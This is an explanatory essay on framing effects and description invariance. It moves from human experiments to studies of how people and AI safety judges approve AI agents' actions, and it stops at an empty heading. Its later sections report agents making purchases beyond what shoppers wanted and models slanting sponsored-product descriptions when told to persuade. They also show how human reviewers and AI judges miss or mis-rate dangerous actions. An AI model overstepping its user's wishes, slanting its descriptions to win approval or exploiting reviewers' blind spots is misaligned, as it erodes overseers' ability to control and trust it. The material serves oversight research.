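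Speakers can give these clues without realising it. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, asked 200 Japanese respondents to describe a glass filled to half its capacity. Forty percent chose "half full" when the glass had started empty, compared with 21% when it had started full. In a second experiment, 150 people first estimated the contents of a nearly empty or nearly full glass in a picture, supposedly as a separate task. The picture affected how they described the next glass, with 52% choosing "half full" after the nearly empty one and 33% after the nearly full one. But none of the people whose choice fitted this pattern mentioned the picture as a reason.

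A speaker's wording can also reveal an opinion. In a 1989 experiment much like Claus and Walch's, people gave a research team more money when they read about its successes than when they read about its failures. To study the speaker's side of the same problem, Sher and McKenzie had people read about a brilliant team or a hopeless one, both with the same success rate, and then describe the team to a manager. People were more likely to mention successes if the team was brilliant. A manager who hears about a team's successes therefore has some reason to think the speaker admires it.

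### Whether people act on the clues

Even if people give and notice such clues, the clues might not be what causes framing effects. The psychologist Lim Leong and colleagues tested this in 2017 with the basketball player whom Fisher later used as an example. They used three groups:

- The first group read either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" and rated the player's value to a team. They rated him higher after reading about the shots he made.
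- The second group read one of the two wordings and estimated how a typical player performs. People who read about shots made tended to think that typical players make fewer.
- The third group read that the player made 40% and missed 60%, together with an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated him higher if the estimate came from someone who had read "made".

The third group never saw a one-sided description, so the inference about typical players was enough to produce the effect. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the usual effect comes from this inference.

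In their second experiment, people who knew more about basketball were much less affected by the wording, presumably because they already knew how well players usually shoot. But the wording of a medical treatment's results affected them as much as it affected everyone else, so they were not just harder to sway in general.

A board member who doesn't know how long such moves usually take might infer from "able to open records for exactly 18 of the day's 24 hours" that 18 hours is unusually good. Both of the hospital's descriptions could include the usual figure for similar hospitals, so that the member would have less reason to guess it from the wording.

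A reader who treats wording as a clue should ignore wording that nobody chose. Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, tested this with 439 students. Some were told that a fellow recruiter had chosen how to describe the basketball player, and others were told that a computer had picked the description at random. The wording affected both groups, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. Two further experiments used packages of ground beef with torn labels, so a friend reading the label could see only "85% lean" or only "15% fat". Students responded to the friend's wording about as strongly whether or not the tear explained it.

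Leong suspects that people draw these inferences too automatically to adjust them when they learn how the wording was chosen. Sher and McKenzie had earlier compared this to still reading a slight smile as happiness after learning that a nervous disorder causes it. This may explain the students' ratings, but it does not justify them, because a student who knows that a computer picked the words at random has no reason to treat them as a clue about the player.

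People did adjust in a game Leong ran with 73 pairs of students. One player in each pair knew how full two cups were and described one by how full or how empty it was. The other player guessed whether this cup was fuller than the second, hidden cup. When both players scored points for a correct guess, guessers said "fuller" 76% of the time after a "full" description and 33% of the time after an "empty" one. When the describers scored for incorrect guesses instead, the figures were 51% and 50%. The describers also stopped choosing their words according to which cup was fuller.

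The game made it unusually easy to learn when to ignore the wording, because players had 16 rounds under each scoring rule and heard after every round whether the guess was correct. A patient who signs one consent form gets no such practice. Some of the difference under shared incentives may also have come from matching words. When Leong asked another 49 pairs whether the hidden cup was fuller or emptier, they were equally likely to settle on the opposite code.

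None of this yet justifies changing one's answer in the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues admit that nobody has shown that information leakage explains the change there. Each version of the problem describes both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths, so it is unclear why the choice of wording would recommend one programme over the other.

Sher and McKenzie offer preliminary evidence. They gave people complete descriptions, asked which programme they preferred, and then had them describe both to a committee. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But whichever programme they preferred, people usually mentioned both lives saved and deaths when describing the gamble. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a listener could infer from the original wordings,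 which describe both programmes in the same terms.

### Preferences with gaps

People's values may also be too imprecise to rank every pair of options. Someone might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which buying it stops being worthwhile.

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a person who scores options on two attributes and gives the first between two and three times as much weight as the second. The person has not settled on any particular weight in that range. An option that scores 5 on both attributes, written (5, 5), could have these rivals:

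| Option | Value if the first attribute counts double | Value if it counts triple |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 15 | 20 |
| (4, 6) | 14 | 18 |
| (4, 7.5) | 15.5 | 19.5 |

The first option is better than (4, 6) at every weight in the range. But whether it is better than (4, 7.5) depends on the weight, so the person's values don't determine which of those two is better.

The person does not value the two options equally. If they did, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better choice. But raising (4, 7.5) to (4, 7.6) changes its values to 15.6 and 19.6, which is still above (5, 5) at one end of the range and below it at the other. If the person chooses (5, 5) under one wording and (4, 7.5) under another, neither choice conflicts with their values, so the switch is not evidence of a bad choice.

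McKenzie and colleagues argue that a theory of rational choice can't dictate what people value or how precisely they value it. If they are right, a defender of invariance can't object that a rational person would fill such gaps. Their argument is plausible for hats, and even more so for a hospital board that has to compare a day's disruption with years of maintenance costs.

Preferences can also have gaps because a person's values conflict. Sher and McKenzie discuss both sources of gaps in their 2022 commentary, *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*. The standard example of conflict is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt one duty to leave the country to fight the Nazis and another to stay home with his mother. He could rank his options by either duty, but he had no principle for choosing between the duties.

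### Bermúdez and Fisher

The commentary responds to the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who argues that people facing such conflicts can rationally prefer an outcome under one description and not under another. In one of his examples, Macbeth would rather take the throne bravely than keep his duty to King Duncan, but would rather keep his duty than murder Duncan. Macbeth knows that taking the throne means murdering Duncan. Bermúdez says that preferences like these are about framed outcomes, meaning outcomes seen in a particular way. He thinks a rational person should be able to look at a hard choice from several perspectives, and different descriptions can bring different perspectives to mind.

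In *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022), Fisher replied that the people in Bermúdez's examples know that both descriptions refer to one outcome, so she sees no good reason to treat their preferences as being only about the outcome under each description. She later added that Bermúdez restricts invariance partly to bring the theory closer to how people behave. She thinks there is less need for this restriction because her refined principle already allows many apparent violations, but she acknowledges that he has other arguments.

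Fisher's first reply is convincing if Macbeth really holds both preferences at once. But he may not have decided how to weigh ambition against loyalty. He could then recognise that both descriptions refer to the same murder and still have no ranking between committing it and doing his duty. Her reply therefore does not defeat the case for incomplete preferences, which does not require preferences about framed outcomes.

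It is harder to tell whether such gaps explain any particular framing effect. Bermúdez applies his account to self-control, fairness and cooperation, and McKenzie and colleagues note that he doesn't use it to explain simple risky choices like those in the disease problem.

### What people think about their own answers

Kahneman and Tversky supported invariance partly by reporting that people who had answered inconsistently wished to be consistent, but they gave no figures. In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* (Frisch, 1989), 31 students answered both versions of the disease problem on a ten-point scale. Although 65% answered the two versions differently, only 10% said after comparing them that the versions should be treated differently. Even if that entire 10% had answered differently, about 85% of the students whose answers differed would still have endorsed consistency.

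Frisch found less agreement in two experiments published in 1993. Among people whose answer to the disease problem changed with the wording, 69% in the first experiment and 47% in the second said both versions should be treated the same.

McKenzie and colleagues describe three later experiments in which they also gave people arguments for and against invariance. In the first, people considered a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that the results were the same. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Reading an argument for invariance, an argument about information leakage, or both made no significant difference.

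In the second experiment, people rated how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat", in either order. The two ratings differed for 45% of people. When they saw the descriptions together, 15% changed their ratings, mostly to make them match. They then rated how reasonable it is to respond differently to the two descriptions, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, both before and after reading arguments on each side.

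| | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| People whose beef ratings had differed | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| People whose beef ratings had matched | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The third experiment used a version of the disease problem. Under the lives-saved wording, 71% of people chose the certain programme, compared with 55% under the deaths wording, and about 20% switched in the predicted direction. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), people gave answering differently an average rating of 0.4. The average was 1.3 among those who had switched in that direction and 0.1 among the rest. The arguments, which this time concerned conflicting goals rather than information leakage, had almost no effect.

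So people agree on invariance much less widely than Kahneman suggested, but the evidence that they reject it is also weak. The people whose beef ratings differed were barely above the midpoint, and people who have just given two different answers may want to defend them. The figures for the third experiment cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments. A 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck, which McKenzie and colleagues mention, took another approach and got rather different results.

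### When the approver takes the wording as advice

Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, argues that framing can be implicit testimony, which a rational person may take into account. An approver who trusts the presenter would then be right to approve more readily after reading a favourable description. But the observer usually wants to know whether someone other than the presenter thinks the plan is good.

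Suppose half the plans put to the hospital's board are good. The head of technology describes 80% of the good plans favourably and 80% of the bad plans unfavourably. A board member who judged only the facts would approve 70% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, and the member's errors are independent of the head of technology's.

A member who wants to approve a plan whenever it is more likely to be good than bad does best by always following the wording. A favourable description makes the odds 4 to 1 that a plan is good. If the member's own judgement is negative, the odds fall to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, which still favours approval. After an unfavourable description, even a positive judgement raises the odds to only ¼ × 7/3, or about 0.6 to 1. The member makes the right decision 80% of the time by following the wording, compared with 70% when judging alone.

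In an invariance test, this member would have a wording gap of 100 percentage points despite reasoning perfectly. But an observer who has read the description would learn nothing more about the plan from the member's approval. The table compares this presenter with one who gains from approval and describes every plan favourably.

| | Presenter favours good plans | Presenter describes every plan favourably |
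|---|---|---|
| Right decisions by a member who follows the wording | 80% | 50% |
| Right decisions by a member who judges alone | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that a favourably described plan is good, before the vote | 80% | 50% |
| The same chance after a member who follows the wording approves | 80% | 50% |
| The same chance after a member who judges alone approves | 90% | 70% |

With the trustworthy presenter, the member who follows the wording makes better decisions, but the member who judges alone is more useful to the observer. The difference matters if the hospital wants two checks. If it adopts every plan that the presenter describes favourably, it accepts 20% of the bad plans and 80% of the good ones. If it also requires approval from a member who judges alone, it accepts only 6% of the bad plans, but also only 56% of the good ones.

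Deference can still be informative when the observer knows less than the approver. An auditor who never sees the description learns from a deferential approval that the plan has an 80% chance of being good, because the member passes on the presenter's opinion. The approval may also show that the member trusts the presenter, perhaps after working with them for ten years. For an auditor who knows neither of them, this is useful evidence of the presenter's reliability, but it is not a separate judgement of the plan.

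The presenter who describes everything favourably gives the member no such reason to defer. Fisher notes that a listener who knows that a speaker is insincere or unreliable can't rely on the usual clues. A member who knows about the presenter's habit should therefore judge the plans without deferring to the presenter. A member who doesn't know will approve every plan, and an auditor who makes the same error will think that 80% of the approved plans are good when only half are.

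Presenters can probably exploit this. Sher and McKenzie asked people to persuade someone to choose either the certain programme or the gamble in the disease problem. Those arguing for the certain programme were more likely to pick the lives-saved wording. Approvers are sometimes suspicious enough to resist. Leong cites a game in which players could accept a default set by another player. When the two players' interests matched, they accepted it 90% of the time, and when their interests conflicted, 58% of the time. That lower rate is still high, and the experiment with the random computer suggests that telling approvers where the wording came from may not be enough to make them resist.

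A tester can use the same disclosure to check whether deference explains a gap in approval between wordings. If approvers know and believe that a computer assigned the descriptions at random, the wording can't be the presenter's advice. Any remaining gap must have another explanation, even if the habit behind it is sensible elsewhere.

### When a plan is acceptable but not preferred

An observer gets better evidence when the approver's preferences are incomplete. Suppose a board member approves the records plan under one description and rejects it under the other because he or she hasn't settled how to weigh its cost against its benefits. If the member understood the plan, the approval shows that it is acceptable, meaning that the member's values don't rank it below keeping the old system. That may be all an auditor needs to know. But the approval doesn't show that the member prefers the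 plan, because rejecting it was acceptable too.

If the presenter wants what is best for the hospital, letting the wording decide may do little harm, since the member can accept either outcome. But a presenter who gains from approval can word every such proposal so that it is approved, and a series of individually acceptable decisions can leave the hospital worse off.

Suppose the board's values match the numerical example, with reliability as the first attribute and ease of use as the second. Its current system scores (5, 5). The presenter gives a favourable description of a system that scores (4, 7.5), and the board approves the change. A year later the presenter does the same for a system that scores (5, 4.9). If reliability counts double, this system is worth 14.9 and the one it would replace is worth 15.5. If reliability counts triple, the values are 19.9 and 19.5, so the board's values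 don't rule out this change either. After two acceptable approvals, the hospital has a system that is just as reliable as the original and harder to use.

McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices that are each unobjectionable can be harmful in combination, as in the gambles where most people chose a combination that was $10 worse. They doubt that this happens often outside experiments, partly because people tend to stick to their arbitrary choices. A board that remembered why it gave up reliability for ease of use might refuse to reverse the trade on worse terms. A new board might accept those terms, so an auditor should compare the latest plan with both the original system and the one it replaces.

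The observer also needs evidence that gaps in the member's preferences caused the switch, because someone who misread the plan could give the same two answers. A tester could ask members how much they value each attribute, then propose plans that are worse under every weighting they consider reasonable, such as replacing (5, 5) with (4, 6). If members also approve those plans when they are described favourably, imprecise values can't explain the approval, and the approval doesn't even show that a plan is acceptable.

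## What approvals of AI agents' actions respond to

AI agents that edit files, send messages or spend money often stop to ask a person for permission. Several studies from 2026 show that people approve fewer unsafe actions when the screen shows more of the relevant facts, and people also seem to miss more dangerous commands as a session goes on. But no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned equivalent descriptions of an agent's plan to the people approving it. The nearest evidence comes from studies that changed something else, such as the layout of the screen, or that tested AI models instead of people.

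### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This difference measures neither invariance nor discrimination, because plans and commands differ in content, length and frequency. The 97% is also hard to interpret by itself, since a careful reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were safe.

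To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The study changed only the prompt's text, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The study tests discrimination, because the displayed command differed in substance from the one it replaced.

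The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

Suppose that 1 command in 100 is dangerous, and that users approve 97% of the safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 commands:

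- Users approve 9,603 of the 9,900 safe commands.
- They also approve about 86 of the 100 dangerous ones.
- The dangerous share of approved commands is 86 ÷ 9,689, or about 0.9%.

An approval therefore lowers the chance of danger from 1 in 100 to about 0.9 in 100. At the late-session rate, it hardly lowers the chance. A rejection is more informative, because it raises the chance to about 4 in 100.

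The 97% rate comes from Claude Code users doing their own work, while the other rate comes from testers who worked in an artificial environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. People may guard their own files more carefully. But even if users stopped dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, an approved command would still have about a 0.6 in 100 chance of being dangerous.

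Anthropic was also justifying its replacement of most permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the check stopped safe commands in this study, so the study alone can't show how well either one distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones.

Approvers can also fail at discrimination by missing problems when they are looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily caught defects that caused a visible failure but often missed those that didn't, while remaining highly confident.

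### The same facts on two screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing invariance with human approvers. It studies requests that can look harmless to someone who doesn't know what the agent did earlier. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent fills a file called report.csv with raw invoice rows, then asks to send it to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

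Eighty volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total. Each person used one of four screens:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact file, recipient and other settings.
- The log added the user's original instructions and a list of what the agent had done, in time order.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect just above the decision buttons.

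The last two columns below are new calculations from the approval rates. The figures in bits measure how much information a reviewer's answer gives about whether a request is safe, assuming half of all requests are unsafe. A perfect reviewer would score 1 bit.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Bits per answer | Unsafe share of approved requests, if 1 in 100 requests is unsafe |
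|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.13 | 0.6% |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.19 | 0.5% |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.24 | 0.4% |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.30 | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Approval of unsafe requests fell by 22.5 points between the plain prompt and the log, while approval of safe requests fell by only about 4. People took longer to answer with the log, a median of 39 seconds compared with 16 for the plain prompt.

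The log and the ledger showed the same facts in different arrangements, so comparing them bears on invariance. People approved unsafe requests 8.3 points less often with the ledger. After adjusting for task type and order, Hossain and colleagues estimated the difference at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The data are therefore compatible with arrangement having no effect.

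The study was too small to settle the question. Detecting a difference between 32.5% and 24.2% takes about 450 independent decisions per screen, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two wordings. Each screen had 120 decisions on unsafe requests, made by only 20 people. Hossain and colleagues also do not say that they assigned people to the screens at random.

A clear gap in a larger study would not necessarily mean that approvers were responding to tone or emphasis. Someone reading the log has to notice that two entries several lines apart add up to a forbidden transfer, whereas the ledger combines them. An approver who missed the transfer in the log would be like a board member who fails to subtract 18 from 24. The ledger also highlights the events that matter, so a reader might infer that somebody considers them suspicious, even though they are never labeled that way. In that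 case, the two screens would be logically equivalent but not information-equivalent.

Even the ledger's results may overstate how well approvers would do in everyday use. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert. Approvers who see one unsafe request in a hundred may behave more like Anthropic's testers.

### The same actions under three permission designs

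In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found larger differences in how often people approved the same actions. Yan asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The user's requests required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other 7 went beyond those requests, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

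In one design, participants approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participants. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money. They then received prompts only for actions under an "ask" rule.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when shown | Overreaching actions that went ahead |
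|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AI model screens actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| User sets rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

Every design used the same plain-language description of each action, so wording does not explain this range of 26.5 points. The designs differed in when participants were asked, how much each decision covered and which actions participants saw. In the rules design, for example, participants who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so the prompts went disproportionately to people who were open to saying yes.

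This selection can't explain the whole difference. The 35 people who set rules faced 245 overreaching actions in total, saw 199 of them, and approved 133. Even if they had refused all 46 of the others, their approval rate would have been 54%. Having fewer prompts doesn't explain the difference either, since people in the design with AI screening received about as few. But Yan randomly assigned only the earlier participants and recruited the last ones just for the rules design, so the groups may have differed from the start.

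In the same study, people who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones. If the two kinds were equally common, each answer would carry about 0.26 bits of information on whether the action was required or overreaching, close to the figure for Hossain and colleagues' log.

Approving an overreaching action was not always a mistake, because Yan counted anything outside the original requests as overreach, and people may welcome some of it. When participants decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. This 67-point range is much wider than the range between designs, so approval depended heavily on the proposed action.

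### Framing effects in AI models

Anthropic's automated check now answers many approval requests that would otherwise go to people, so AI models are worth testing as approvers too. Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a tester can start a new conversation for each wording so that the first answer can't influence the second.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the invariance test that most resembles an approval. The test used 240 scenarios in which someone considers a consequential step, such as starting a treatment or making an investment. Each version of a scenario gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain to the proposed step.

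The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. Most changes were from uncertain under the success wording to no under the failure wording, or from yes to uncertain. If a system lets an action proceed only after a yes, Zhang and colleagues' counts imply that the wording would change the outcome in 11% to 13% of cases. If it refers uncertain cases to a person, the wording would often determine whether a person decides.

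Zhang and colleagues also ran a retest control with three of the models. The models' answers disagreed in 34.3% of comparisons between different wordings and in 7.1% of comparisons between exact repetitions, so noise explains only a small part of the effect. Telling the models to base their answers on the underlying probabilities reduced the disagreement between wordings to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities reduced it to 6.7%, about the level of noise. Complete descriptions helped these models more than they helped the people in DeKay's experiment.

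*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested invariance with choices closer to the disease problem. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose between a certain option and a gamble. With nothing else to read, they chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording than under the gain wording. The descriptions were incomplete, as in the original disease problem.

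The models could also open cards with more details about the options. Every model's gap was smaller with two cards than with none, although GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 points with no cards to 66 with four. But most of the cards counted against the gamble, which gave the models more reason to choose the certain option under either wording. That would make the gap smaller even if the wording still influenced them.

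*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. It reported that models trained for mathematical reasoning were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were more sensitive than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the insensitive group, but its advice changed with the wording in 33% of cases in the separate study by Zhang and colleagues.

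The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Ge and colleagues' consistency score is highest when a model switches gambles between the gain and loss versions. A model that maximises its expected payoff would also switch if every gain became an equal loss. This suggests that the loss versions changed the outcomes, for example from winning $100 to losing $100, rather than describing the same outcomes differently. If so, the experiment does not measure description invariance.

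The wording of the question can matter as well as the wording of the plan. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models questions such as "Is this a courts question?" and the negated version, "This is not a courts question, correct?" Models with good average accuracy could still get some versions of a question wrong. Some versions added a premise that favoured one answer, so only part of the work tests equivalent wordings.

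### When the choice stays the same

A model can choose the same option under both wordings and still be affected by the wording. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In an edited version of the disease problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, so the wording gap and the flip rate were both zero. But the loss wording lowered the probability Jev gave to the gamble by about 11 points on average.

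In the original problem, the share of responses choosing the certain programme fell only from 100% to 97% under the deaths wording, but the probability of the gamble rose by about 34 points. Jev's confidence scores imply that the probability of the certain programme fell from about 95% to about 60%.

The choices barely changed because Jev always picks the option with the higher probability, so a shift from 95% to 60% does not change its choice. A system that acted only on probabilities of at least 90% would accept the certain programme under one wording but not the other. A tester should therefore record any probabilities that an AI approver gives, and include plans close enough to the threshold for a change in wording to affect the decision.

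Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that a test can also mislead by naming the psychological effect under study. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B showed a wording gap of about 2 points when the prompt presented the problem as a routine task. When the prompt named the effect, the gap was 62 points in the disease problem and 79 in an invented scenario, and the model may have been producing the result it had learned to associate with framing experiments. The small gap doesn't prove invariance either, because the model nearly always chose the certain option, which could have hidden a shift like Jev's. Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

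Famous problems can also make a model look better than it is. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a well-known question about whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly in all 500 responses, but it was wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version that tested the same rule of probability. Results from the disease problem may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would handle a hospital's records plan.

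### Rules, context and appeals

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both invariance and discrimination in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Their AI judges read a record of an agent's actions and a safety policy, then decided whether the agent had acted safely. Weng and colleagues reworded the policy and kept the agent's actions fixed. Three annotators checked that each rewording preserved details such as the policy's strictness and exceptions.

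Equivalent rewordings changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the share that changed on exact repetition. Of these rewordings, moving the exceptions to the start of the policy had the largest effect for three of the four main judges. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction.

Even the smallest response to a real change was over three times the largest excess from rewording. This seems to contradict Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges reacted to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. Still, a 9% effect would be a serious problem for an approver that handles thousands of actions. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes under equivalent rewordings.

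*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) uses a similar design for AI shopping agents, with 24 paraphrases of the user's instruction about when to buy without asking. Both studies reword the rule, not the plan under review.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 AI safety judges would change their verdicts when given new information about a case or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but were unlikely to change their verdicts when it conflicted with their existing view of what is safe. Such a judge could still pass an invariance test, as could the administrator who approves every plan.

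*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports that AI models were also hard to sway with a more personal appeal. Models asking other models for a share of a sum of money got 19.8% when prompted to write about one person and 22.0% when prompted to write about a group. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects. However, a story about one person is not equivalent to a story about a group, so the experiment tests persuasion rather than invariance or discrimination.

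### AI-written wording and human choices

There is some evidence that an AI presenter's choice of words can influence people. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 336 people talk to a chatbot while deciding how to change US defence spending. Some talked to a neutral chatbot and others to one of two that framed the issue in terms of particular values. People who heard a value-based framing made significantly different budget choices from those who talked to the neutral chatbot. When the framing conflicted with their own values, some held to their original preference more strongly.

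Wise and colleagues controlled the content of the conversations, but an appeal to a value can give someone a new reason for a choice. The result therefore shows that AI-written framing can influence people, but not that they violated invariance. To show a violation, a tester would need two texts that contain the same information.

AI models can also introduce a frame without being asked. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines how models change a text's framing when they summarise it. It measures the models' wording, not readers' responses, so it tests neither invariance nor discrimination. But it describes a likely source of frames in approval requests, because an agent that asks for permission usually has to summarise a longer plan. Yan lists varying the wording of an agent's actions among the experiments still to be done.

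## A procedure for testing approvals of AI-written plans

An organisation whose staff approve an AI agent's plans could combine the methods described so far to find out how much those approvals depend on wording. Nobody appears to have run the full procedure proposed below.

1. Record the plan's actions and consequences without relying on the presenter's account of them.
2. Have someone other than the presenter write a favourable and an unfavourable description from the record.
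3. Make a copy of the plan that is clearly worse in one respect, and describe it in the same two ways.
4. Have independent checkers work out the consequences of each description and compare them with the record.
5. Decide which results would count as a failure, and what would then happen to approvals.
6. Give each approver one version of the plan in one wording, choosing both at random.
7. Some weeks later, show the approvers the same version again. A random third read identical text, a third read text with a trivial edit, and a third read the other wording.
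8. Report the wording gap and discrimination together.

A test answer should not trigger any action. The approval software only records it, and any real decision about the plan goes through the usual channel. Otherwise a manager's yes could start the worse version of a plan, or whether a good plan goes ahead could depend on which wording the manager was randomly shown.

A trivial edit, such as swapping two clauses, makes the text harder to recognise without making it more or less favourable, so approvers are less likely to repeat an answer from memory. If answers change much more often after trivial edits than after exact repetition, the tester should use the rate of change after trivial edits as the measure of noise.

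### Recording and describing the plan

If the tester took the facts from the AI planner's own description, every variant would repeat the planner's errors. Hossain and colleagues' ledger screen avoids this problem with a recorder that logs the commands an agent actually issues, with their settings and effects, rather than the agent's account of them. A monitor then traces which files contain data from which others and works out what the next action would do. If part of the history is missing, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

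On 120 requests that broke the user's rules, the monitor flagged 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it flagged 69 when the log was complete and 51 when it was incomplete. So even a record that is independent of the presenter can have gaps.

A recorder can only log past events, so someone other than the planner also has to estimate a future plan's costs and risks. The plan that runs must be the one the approver read about. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact action and check again if the action's settings change after the review.

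*Preference Is Not Permission*, an October 2026 paper on AI shopping agents, shows why an agent's own assessment isn't enough. Some agents bought products when the evidence about a feature the shopper cared about was missing or contradictory. The agents' reading of the evidence would have stopped only 60% of these purchases. A separate model that read only the shopper's concern and the product information stopped all of them, although the scenarios made the missing evidence easy to spot.

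Whoever writes the descriptions should have no stake in whether the plan is approved. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI models described sponsored and unsponsored books to shoppers. Models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for the sponsored books. Without those instructions, their descriptions of the two kinds of book barely differed.

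### A published set of paraphrases and trivial edits

*Preference Is Not Permission* also provides an example of the variants. In that paper, Ryotaro Shimizu, Sai HtaungKham and Mo Fan wanted to know whether their results depended on how the shopper phrased a standing instruction to the agent. Their starting instruction told the agent to buy the best match without checking back, provided it looked suitable.

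They had GPT-5-mini write about five times as many rewordings as they needed. Another model turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let them score how similar any two sentences were. They discarded rewordings that were nearly identical to another one (similarity above 0.965) or too far from the original (below 0.80). Counting the original, 24 paraphrases remained. They also made 8 placebo edits, which made only minor changes such as reordering clauses or adding "Please".

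The researchers then tested sixteen models on purchases with good evidence and purchases with weak evidence. Across the paraphrases, the share of weak-evidence purchases that went ahead had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for the typical model and 22 points for the most variable one. No paraphrase made any model buy more readily on weak evidence than on good evidence.

The placebo results are harder to interpret. The researchers report that real changes to how much freedom the shopper gave the agent produced 3.8 times as much variance as these edits. The standard deviations are about 24 points for the real changes and 12 for the placebo edits, and 12 points is a lot for adding "Please". Some of it may be noise, which the researchers could have measured by repeating the same wording.

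A test of human approvers would have to reword the plan itself, not a standing rule. A similarity score can't confirm that two descriptions are equivalent, because two sentences can be about the same thing but state different figures. Using 24 paraphrases in the same neutral tone may produce only a small gap in approval, even among approvers who would be swayed by a more slanted description, so the procedure uses one description that favours the plan and one that doesn't.

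The researchers' method of changing a plan's substance is easier to copy. They started with a purchase that was favourable in every respect and usually changed one fact at a time, such as whether the shopper could return the item. The exception was a suspicious bargain that combined an unexplained discount with an unrated seller, so they needed a follow-up to learn that the unrated seller alone was enough to stop some models.

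Fifteen people also judged how far the agent should go in each case. Pairs of them gave the same answer 71% of the time when the sale was final, but only 34% when the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. A tester should therefore make the worse copy differ in something people agree matters.

### A worked example with invented numbers

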